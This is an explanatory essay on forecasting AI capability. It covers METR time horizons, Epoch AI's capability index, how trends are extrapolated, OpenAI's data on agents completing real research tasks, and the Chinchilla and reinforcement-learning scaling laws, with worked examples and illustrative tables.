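In November METR published results on new, harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, well beyond the scale's old limit of 16 hours. METR also added more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical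 arguments less well than people did. Using the 27-hour figure to judge what these models can do on open-ended work would therefore be badly misleading.

### The capability index

Epoch AI's index doesn't require anyone to time people. It uses scores that already exist, from Epoch AI's own tests and from other groups, and estimates where each model and each benchmark belongs on a common scale. The formula that Ho and colleagues use is

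score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A steep slope means that a small difference in capability makes a big difference to the score. The curve has the same shape as METR's. But METR measures difficulty directly, by timing people, whereas Ho and colleagues have to infer it from the models' scores.

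A made-up example with three models and two tests shows how this works:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | not tested | 73% |

Suppose both tests have a slope of 1. A score of 50% then puts a model level with the test, 73% puts it one unit above, 88% two units above, and 27% one unit below. If the easy test is at 0, A is at 0 and B is at 2. B is one unit below the hard test, so the hard test is at 3, and C is at 4. A and C are now on the same scale, although they never took the same test.

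The answer depends on the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, the same scores would put that test at 2.5 and C at 3, halving the gap between B and C. The table doesn't show which slope is right. To estimate it, Epoch AI needs scores from several models on both tests.

The real calculation used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions, so they fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0. They also fixed its slope at 1, which sets the size of the unit.

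On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, o1 at 2.28 and GPT-5 at 2.65. (Epoch AI has since rescaled its public index, and GPT-5 is now at 150.) The numbers mean little by themselves, but they can be compared with a familiar gap, such as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A smaller model, o1-mini, is at 2.16, about halfway between the two.

Another way is to convert them into time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that METR had also measured and checked it on the rest:

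time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

For GPT-5 this gives about 181 minutes, between METR's old figure of 138 and its newer one of 214. Across models, the index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon and did better than most individual benchmarks.

A single number can't show what a model is especially good at. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. The index is also least certain at the top of its scale. Almost every model scores near zero on the newest benchmarks, so there is little evidence of how hard they are, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated that difficulty.

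### Records that don't join up

Forecasters often want to connect a capability scale to something that drives progress, such as training compute. Costa set out to forecast capability milestones in this way but found that the public data could not support it. He published an audit of the data instead, covering evidence up to 12 August 2026. It begins with an equation for what a score depends on:

Y = h_{b,v}(θ_{m,t}; p, r, j) + ε

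Y is the score and θ is the ability of model m at date t. The function h depends on the benchmark b and its version v. The other terms are the prompts or scaffold (p), the inference budget (r), the judge or scoring method (j) and random error (ε). Costa uses the equation as a list of the things that can change a score when the model's ability stays the same, and doesn't try to estimate all of them. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 mainly because of a change in the benchmark version (v), and the gains that McFadyen and colleagues found with larger token budgets came from the inference budget (r).

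Costa looked for training compute and a METR time horizon for 62 systems and found both for only seven. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but METR had measured none of them. METR had measured 26 of the 27 closed systems, but 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. The gaps reflect what companies choose to disclose, so a forecaster can't treat them as random. A curve of time horizon against compute would be based on only seven systems from a narrow period.

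Most of the quantitative results in the audit also came from one source, METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme, which supplied 52 of the 71 (73%). These are the 50% and 80% horizons for each of 26 systems, so the share depends partly on which systems Costa chose and how he counted results. But all 52 rely on the same tasks and human timings, so a flaw in either could affect them all.

Costa also compared METR's two task sets, using seven models that had results on both. The slope between old and new horizons on a logarithmic scale would be 1 if multiplying every old horizon by the same number gave the new one. He found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so a model with twice another's horizon on the old set would have about 2.3 times the other's horizon on the new one. In METR's own figures, Opus 4.5's horizon was 34 times that of the November 2023 GPT-4 on the old tasks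 and 89 times on the new ones.

Joining old and new results therefore requires a conversion, and seven models are too few to estimate it precisely. Costa estimates that it would take about 31 shared models to reliably detect a slope that differs from 1 by 10%. He recommends that whenever testers change a benchmark, they run both versions on a planned set of models that covers the whole range of ability.

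### Whether the units are equal

Even if testers solved all these problems and produced a long, consistent series, that alone would not show whether a new model was a big leap or whether progress was speeding up. These judgements need an *interval scale*, on which one unit is the same amount everywhere, as one degree Celsius is. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property.

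He argues that a score reflects what people care about only if it measures some underlying trait and that trait matches what people mean by capability. Roughly meeting both conditions is enough to rank two models, but measuring the gap between them requires meeting both almost exactly. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call the first pupil 50% better.

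In Epoch AI's index, the distances depend on the assumed S-shaped curve. B is two units above A in the example only because the logistic function equals 88% at 2. Other curves would give different distances, and some fit the benchmark data just as well. Lewis thinks this matters little for the overall picture and worries more about the benchmarks themselves. Their designers aim to distinguish between the models available at the time, so the tests change as the models do. He found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones.

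The index can separate better models from steeper tests only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape, which Lewis doubts. He suggests that the index may have grown faster from 2024 partly because new reasoning tests arrived at the same time as the first reasoning models. METR's trend also became steeper around then, at about the point where its tasks change from very short to longer ones. The two scales could share a distortion, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of a real acceleration. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, and it is also consistent with a real acceleration.

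The time horizon seems a better candidate because it is measured in minutes of human work, which are equal units of time with a true zero, though they may not be equal units of *ability*. Lewis argues that the time a person needs grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. If so, a steady improvement in ability would appear as exponential growth in the time horizon. On METR's tasks, a model's time horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6 percentage points in its overall score.

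Lewis also shows that if minutes were units of capability, the update from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. The 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719, a gain of 426. On the 80% horizon the update is only 40% as large as all earlier progress, and Lewis accepts that the measurements are very uncertain at this end of the scale. Even so, few people would say that one update added so much to AI's capability.

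Equal steps on a logarithmic scale of human task time, which METR's charts often use, are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

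One reply is that time is the right unit because employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be about twice as useful. Lewis finds this reasonable but thinks it only helps a little, because a model's economic value also depends on the products built around it and how people use them.

If Lewis is right, we can still rank models, at least roughly, and sometimes tell large gaps between them from small ones. He points out that people can confidently say that the United States is much further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is, without a unit of democracy.

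Forecasts with a checkable target also remain usable. "An AI model will have an 80% time horizon of 40 hours on a named set of tasks by the end of 2027" is true or false regardless of how much capability an hour of time horizon represents. The forecaster still has to choose a scale for extending the trend, since a straight line in log hours is a steep curve in hours. Past results can guide that choice. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted its data much better than linear growth. This supports projecting the time horizon exponentially, but it doesn't show that AI capability in general is growing exponentially.

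For broad questions about AI, Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option. METR has since tried measuring capability in dollars for one narrow kind of research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget with which an AI agent and a human expert would each achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and the human above it.

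The test was a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 worth of work on each 1% increase in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Dollars are equal units, but METR describes its estimate of the human cost as very uncertain, and the result covers only one contest.

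## Extending a trend, and checking it against real work

A time horizon describes a single model, so forecasters project the trend by plotting the horizons of many models against their release dates, fitting a line and extending it. The arithmetic is easy, so forecasters mostly disagree about which models to include and what shape of curve to fit. It is harder to tell whether success on METR's tasks carries over to the work people do in their jobs.

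### From a line to a date

Forecasters fit the line to the logarithm of the horizon, because steady exponential growth is a straight line on that scale:

log₂ h(t) = a + bt

Here h(t) is the time horizon at date t, a is the height of the line at the starting date, and b is the number of doublings per month. The doubling time T is 1/b. If the trend continues, going from a horizon of h₀ to a longer one, H, takes

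T × log₂(H/h₀)

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A popular milestone is a month of work, which METR (2026) counts as 167 hours. That is 6.2 times 27 hours, or about 2.6 doublings (log₂ 6.2). At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes nine to ten months, until about September 2027. At seven months per doubling, the rate in METR's original paper, it takes about 18 months, until about June 2028.

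The time horizon at 50% success has grown faster than the seven-month trend, as it did at 80%. When Kwa and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model's horizon was about an hour. Doubling every seven months would have brought that to about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of what METR measured.

A forecaster could also calculate the trend directly from 1 hour to 27 hours, which is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. But METR changed its tasks twice during that time, and the switch to Time Horizon 1.1 alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If the newest tasks had inflated the 27-hour figure by the same percentage, the doubling time would be 4.9 months.

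The estimated doubling time depends on the starting year. In its Time Horizon 1.1 update, METR (2026) gave a doubling time of about 196 days for its whole series of models, on both the old and new sets of tasks. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones. A late starting year leaves out models built by methods that companies no longer use, but it leaves fewer points to fit. A forecaster who has already seen the chart can also pick the starting year that gives the answer they expected.

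Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the different trends give these dates for a horizon of one working month:

| Trend | Doubling time | Time to 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 9.5 months | September 2027 |
| Line from March 2025 to November 2026 | 4.2 months | 11 months | October 2027 |
| METR, models since 2023, newer tasks | 4.3 months | 11 months | October 2027 |
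| METR, whole series | 6.5 months | 17 months | April 2028 |
| METR, original paper | 7 months | 18 months | June 2028 |

These dates need intervals that allow for two errors. The first is in the starting point. METR estimates this error by bootstrapping: it draws many random samples from its own tasks, repeats the calculation on each, and reports the range that holds 95% of the results. METR puts the usual error at a factor of two, or one doubling, in each direction, so the 9.5 months in the first row could be anywhere from 6 to 13. The error is larger for the newest models. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at the current rate.

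The other error is in the slope, and it grows with the distance projected. METR's 95% interval for the 165-day doubling time ran from 129 to 211 days, so 2.6 doublings would take 11 months at the low end and 18 at the high end. The table also starts from the best model. If that model is above the trend line, every date in the table is too early, and starting from the line itself would be safer.

### Curves that bend

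All of this assumes that the doubling time stays the same. Over a short distance it hardly matters if it doesn't. Over a long one it matters enormously, as a made-up comparison shows. It starts from 27 hours and a 3.6-month doubling time, and the distant target is 125 years of human work, about 13 doublings away:

| Each doubling takes | Time to 167 hours | Time to 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 8.7 months | 27 months |
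| the same time | 9.5 months | 47 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 10.3 months | 90 months |

In the top row the doublings shorten so quickly that the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. The argument for an infinite horizon is that an AI that could do everything people can would have no limit on the length of task it could handle, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. METR calls this a good argument but adds that there is little data on how much faster. In a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changing one parameter that controls this speedup can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

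In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a re-analysis of METR's measurements up to GPT-5.2, four curves fit the data about equally well, including one that levels off, but their forecasts differ widely. The straight line on the logarithmic scale gave a 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033 for reaching a horizon of 125 years, while a quadratic curve gave July 2028 to March 2032. A forecast that far out depends mostly on which curve the forecaster found plausible beforehand.

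Extending the time horizon trend by a year or so can be useful, as long as the forecast includes a range. To extend it several years, a forecaster needs some reason from outside the data to expect the trend to follow one curve rather than another.

### Testing for a break

Whether progress has sped up is easier to investigate, because it concerns the past. One way is to fit a single line to all the data, then two lines with a break between them, and compare the fits. A fair comparison has to penalise the two-line fit for its extra flexibility or test both fits on data not used to make them, because two lines can follow random bumps more closely and so always fit at least as well as one.

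Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) mainly takes the second approach. It covers four measures of capability:

- Epoch AI's own capability index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems

For each measure, Epoch AI tried eight curves. The slowest was a single straight line. Another used one line for *reasoning models* (which work through a problem at length before answering) and a second line for all other models. A third allowed a break at any date, if it improved the fit enough to justify it. The fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

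The test imitates forecasting. For the time horizon, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the later results. It then added one more model to the fitting data and repeated this until the data ran out. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out points changed which curve scored best. It prepared the data in four ways, partly because a company that releases models more often can seem to be progressing faster when it isn't.

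On three of the four measures, progress had clearly accelerated, and the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the current rate of growth. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that progress became 90% faster in April 2024 on the capability index and 40% faster in October 2024 on the time horizon. A 40% speed-up would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

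WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies haven't focused their training on such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

This is good evidence that something changed in 2024, at least for programming and mathematics, but it has a weakness that cross-checking can't remove. Epoch AI chose its list of curves in 2026, after reasoning models had proved important, and a forecaster in 2023 would not have thought to draw a separate line for them. The three accelerating measures also cover work that a computer can mark, which makes it suitable for reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

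Fithian found that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty, so models could have moved through that range quickly without improving much. This doesn't explain the climb from 1 hour to 27 hours, which came after March 2025, when the best models were already past that range. Fithian also does not challenge the exponential trend itself in the re-analysis.

A one-off jump in a trend is easy to confuse with a change in its slope, but the two lead to very different projections. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data in 2026. It found that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord thinks part of this was a jump. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports Ord's argument that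 Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for that gain, progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before.

After two years at 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would have made 3.8 years' worth of progress. At 1.4 times, it would have made 2.8 years' worth, plus the jump. More data will distinguish the two readings, because the jump adds progress only once. METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version, so outsiders can check only part of its case. And METR points out that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

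### What agents finish at OpenAI

METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic score. To find out whether the trend holds for ordinary work, someone has to count how often agents finish the jobs people actually give them. OpenAI has begun to publish such counts for its own researchers.

In November 2026 OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

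iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests. By broader category, success was 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. TechRadar also notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

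These are the best public figures on real AI research work, but they don't come from a controlled test. Researchers decide which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed as the models improved. As a made-up example, suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and coding tasks, and agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring and 25% on coding. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the delegated tasks to half, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 52%.

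The success rate could also understate the improvement, because someone who sees an agent handle an easy three-hour job may give it a harder three-hour job next time. OpenAI's figures don't show which effect was larger.

Increased spending could also have contributed. The median researcher's daily use of agents, at OpenAI's list prices, rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October. Most of the increase may have paid for running more agents at once, but some may have paid for more computation per task, which tends to raise success rates.

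### Naam's gap

These figures pose the most direct challenge to the projections. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* estimates that, in real work, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which has published a similar chart for a single period. The corresponding estimates from benchmarks are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the gap is more than 100-fold.

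Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. He doesn't accuse METR or the AI Futures Project of carelessness, since they had no real-world data when they started. He notes that both had warned of a gap, but he thinks it is now much too large for those warnings to be enough.

Naam gets his benchmark figures by converting scores on the capability index into time horizons, using a rule of thumb that five index points double the 80% horizon. METR's direct measurement for Mythos Preview in May was 3 hours and 6 minutes, about 12 times Naam's OpenAI figure. OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October, so the true gap is probably larger, but how much larger depends on the conversion.

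METR and OpenAI may also be measuring task length differently. METR times people who are new to the project, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain the code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know their own code, a one-hour task at OpenAI could be a full-day task on METR's scale. A 33-fold gap would then shrink to about 2- to 7-fold. Naam puts this effect at up to 10-fold and points out that it can't account for the whole difference.

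Requiring an 80% success rate probably accounts for some of the rest of the gap. Real requests are sometimes unclear or impossible, and tools break. If 15% of tasks fail for such reasons, whatever the model, then a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve from the previous section, this would cut Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon from 70 minutes to 7, but its 50% horizon only from 12 hours to about 6.6.

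Naam has already adjusted his OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous tasks, unsolvable tasks and tool errors, and says the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. Still, a number this sensitive is a poor measure of what a model can do, though it is a better measure of what happens when a busy researcher gives an agent a task and leaves it unsupervised, which is closer to Naam's question.

### Are METR's tasks to blame?

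Some critics think the benchmark was never good enough to support a projection. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. His first objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR scored its tasks for "messiness", which covers features of real work such as changing circumstances and irreversible mistakes. No model in the 2025 paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

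He also worries that models may have seen the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the source of most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions. By his count, nearly two thirds of those METR used carry some risk of this.

Witkin's harshest criticism is of how METR measured the time people take to complete the tasks. METR recruited people mostly through its staff's professional contacts, and Witkin calculates that there were only about three successful attempts per task. METR also paid by the hour, so slow workers earned more.

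The last point is weaker than it sounds, because METR paid bonuses for speed. The fastest person on a task received a bonus equal to their hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone took. Someone paid $75 an hour for a task that averages four hours would earn an extra $75 by wasting an hour, but could lose a $300 bonus. With three people competing, the bonus is worth about $100 to each of them on average, so working slowly would usually lower their expected pay.

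Most of these errors would shift the level of the trend without changing its slope. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, the whole line would be one doubling too high, but the doubling time would be the same. ErnestScribbler re-ran METR's analysis with several treatments of the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in each.

One of the original paper's main authors makes a similar defence in METR's note on the limits of the method. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even sizeable timing errors have little effect on the slope. He considers the slope the paper's most important result and claims little precision for any single model's horizon. He sees little point in asking whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% longer than the previous best.

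The defence doesn't cover every kind of error. If the best engineers did the hardest tasks, METR would have underestimated the length of those tasks in particular, and that would change the slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR. The METR note also concedes a colleague's point that most of the longest tasks have no human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. If newer models have memorised more solutions, that could also steepen the trend.

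Most of the note's other limits concern how far the results apply beyond METR's tasks. In mathematics, METR found horizons similar to those for software. For computer use that relies on vision, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. The author estimated in January that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no link between a job's price and how often a model succeeded at it. Price should roughly track the hours a job takes, and the author doesn't know why it didn't predict success.

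He is also cautious about very long horizons. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, but most projects that take months involve other people. It is unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or would need the feedback a manager normally gives. And an agent that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention may take longer. Doubling the horizon therefore doesn't double the amount of work that people can hand over.

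### Level or rate?

If real-world horizons are shorter than METR's by a constant factor, the projected dates slip by a constant amount. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, which take 18 months at METR's current rate. An ability projected for late 2027 would then move to spring 2029. If real-world horizons are also growing more slowly, the delay gets longer every year, and projections from benchmarks become less useful.

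OpenAI's figures allow a simple check on the rate. Agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, up from 23% of tasks half as long in March. At success rates in this range, the horizon more than doubled in seven months, which is faster than METR's original trend if the mix of tasks stayed about the same.

A rougher calculation gives actual horizons. It fits METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges:

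| Horizon in OpenAI's work | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months |

The time horizon at 50% success is about one-twelfth of METR's 27 hours. Newcomers and maintainers differ by a factor of 5 to 18, so familiarity with the code could explain the whole gap. The doubling time is five months, longer than METR's 3.6 months but shorter than the original seven.

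At 80%, the results are much closer to Naam's. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. The table's bottom row is shaky because it extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a quarter of an hour. Naam's estimate is based on more data and supports the same conclusion.

A growing share of difficult or badly specified requests would explain the slow growth at 80%, and that could easily happen as researchers came to trust their agents. A fixed share of impossible requests would not explain it, because it would lower the horizon in March and October by the same proportion. Models may also really be improving faster at long tasks they sometimes finish than at becoming reliable on short ones. OpenAI's published figures fit either explanation.

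The evidence for a gap in level is therefore strong, but the evidence for a gap in the rate of growth depends on the success rate. Forecasters should choose a success rate to suit the danger or benefit they have in mind. METR notes that some jobs are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more, because mistakes are serious and hard to spot. A company that wants to replace its staff should look at the higher success rates, where it will find slower progress than on the famous chart. An attacker who can try a thousand networks needs only a few successes, so network defenders should pay more attention to the 50% horizon, or an even lower one.

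Benchmarks can also understate progress. According to Rodriguez, METR pointed out that improvement in AI's mathematics scores hadn't sped up much, even while models were solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. Saturation may be part of the reason.

OpenAI's data gives a later date for month-long tasks than METR's trend does. Going from 2.2-hour tasks to month-long ones (167 hours) takes 6.2 doublings. If each doubling takes five months, agents would reach a 50% success rate on month-long research tasks around the middle of 2029. If each takes 3.6 months, which is METR's figure, they would reach it in the late summer of 2028. Both dates are well after September 2027, the date METR's November figures give, and both are based on only four success rates from one company.

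OpenAI could improve on this with fairly little effort. It could keep a random sample of the tasks its researchers delegated in March and give them to each new model with the same budget, so that the mix of tasks stayed the same. It would also have to keep the files and tools as they were in March and have someone grade the results by hand. After a year, OpenAI would have a trend for real work that forecasters could compare with METR's.

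## Projecting from computing power, data and algorithms

A trend line doesn't show why the trend should continue. Forecasters can look for a reason in what companies put into their models. Sarma and colleagues consider growth in compute one of the better signals in AI forecasting, because it follows from the economics of hardware and from large bets by well-informed investors.

A forecaster who uses this method predicts how much compute, data and algorithmic improvement will go into future models, uses those inputs to estimate the models' *loss* (their average error at predicting text), and then uses the loss to estimate their scores on tasks. Researchers understand fairly well how the inputs affect loss, at least for *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but estimates of task scores from loss are much less reliable.

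### From compute to loss

A language model gives a probability to each token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

The best-known formula for loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models at the AI company DeepMind and fitted

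L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by its limited training data.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so a company with a fixed computing budget can train a larger model only by using less data. Earlier research had advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. To check this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed DeepMind's Gopher, which was four times as large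 and had used the same amount of compute.

But their constants were slightly off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published constants worse. The faulty fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the new fit implies about 20, which matches the ratio used for Chinchilla.

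| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit, unrounded (2022) | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Re-analysis (2024) | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

With the newer constants, Chinchilla's loss is

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

Ten times the compute pays for about 3.2 times the parameters (221 billion) and 3.2 times the tokens (4.4 trillion). The loss is then

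1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493 = 1.9211

So ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.053, which is less than 3% of the total but a third of the part that can be removed. The typical probability of the right token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%, and a perfect model would reach only 16.2%. Small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability. By the same formula, Chinchilla's loss was only 0.026 lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored over 7 points higher on MMLU.

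The original constants give a gain of 0.067 for the same tenfold step. Even in the re-analysis, the standard error of E is 0.03, which is large compared with the removable part of Chinchilla's loss, 0.157.

For forecasting, the formula has to hold for models much larger than the ones used to fit it. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a formula fitted to small models of particle-physics data predicted the loss of five larger models, with up to 113 times the compute, to within 0.66%. For Chinchilla, though, an error of 0.66% would equal a quarter of the reduction in loss from ten times the compute.

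Language models have been harder to predict. Researchers still widely use the Chinchilla fitting method, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that its predictions get worse the further they extrapolate in compute. In *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), a newer formula did substantially better on seven held-out runs that used 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the other runs.

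### What has changed since Chinchilla

Companies no longer follow the rule of training on about 20 tokens per parameter. The rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but smaller models are cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers therefore train small models on far more data than the rule recommends.

A more important change for forecasters is that companies now spend much more compute on reinforcement learning and inference, which the Chinchilla formula doesn't cover. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They found that an S-shaped curve with a ceiling fits this kind of training better than a power law:

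R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after C units of compute, R₀ is the share it solved at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. (A and B are unrelated to the constants in the Chinchilla formula.) If B is 1, a model that has made half of its possible gain will have made 91% of it after ten times as much compute, and 99% after a hundred times as much. Past the halfway point, each tenfold increase therefore adds much less than the one before.

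To test the curve, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run, then continued the run to 100,000. The later results followed the curve closely. But the forecast covered only a doubling of compute, and the test problems came from the same mathematics collection as the training problems. The curve's ceiling also depends on the training recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, so a forecaster who treats today's ceiling as permanent could be badly wrong.

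Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried the forecast on other kinds of task in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code, fitted curves to the first 200 steps, and continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The curves predicted later results well in mathematics but less reliably in coding and planning. The mathematics model kept improving roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, while the model trained on both began to level off. During the first 200 steps, a straight line and an S-curve were often almost indistinguishable.

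On many tasks outside mathematics, the same mathematics training also improved one base model's performance and worsened another's. A given amount of extra reinforcement learning compute therefore does not change general ability by a fixed amount.

The exchange rate can also depend on how many tries a model gets. After training, models often solved more problems on the first try but fewer within 1,024 tries. On a planning task that the base model almost never solved, though, the share solved within 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%.

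### From loss to abilities

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text concerns, say, breaking into a computer network. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, notes that loss corresponds closely to capability as long as the training data stay the same, but companies often change their data. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing results and found that a simple relationship between loss and task performance fit closely in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

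Some forecasters skip the loss and predict scores directly from compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, use

−ln Q = A/C^α

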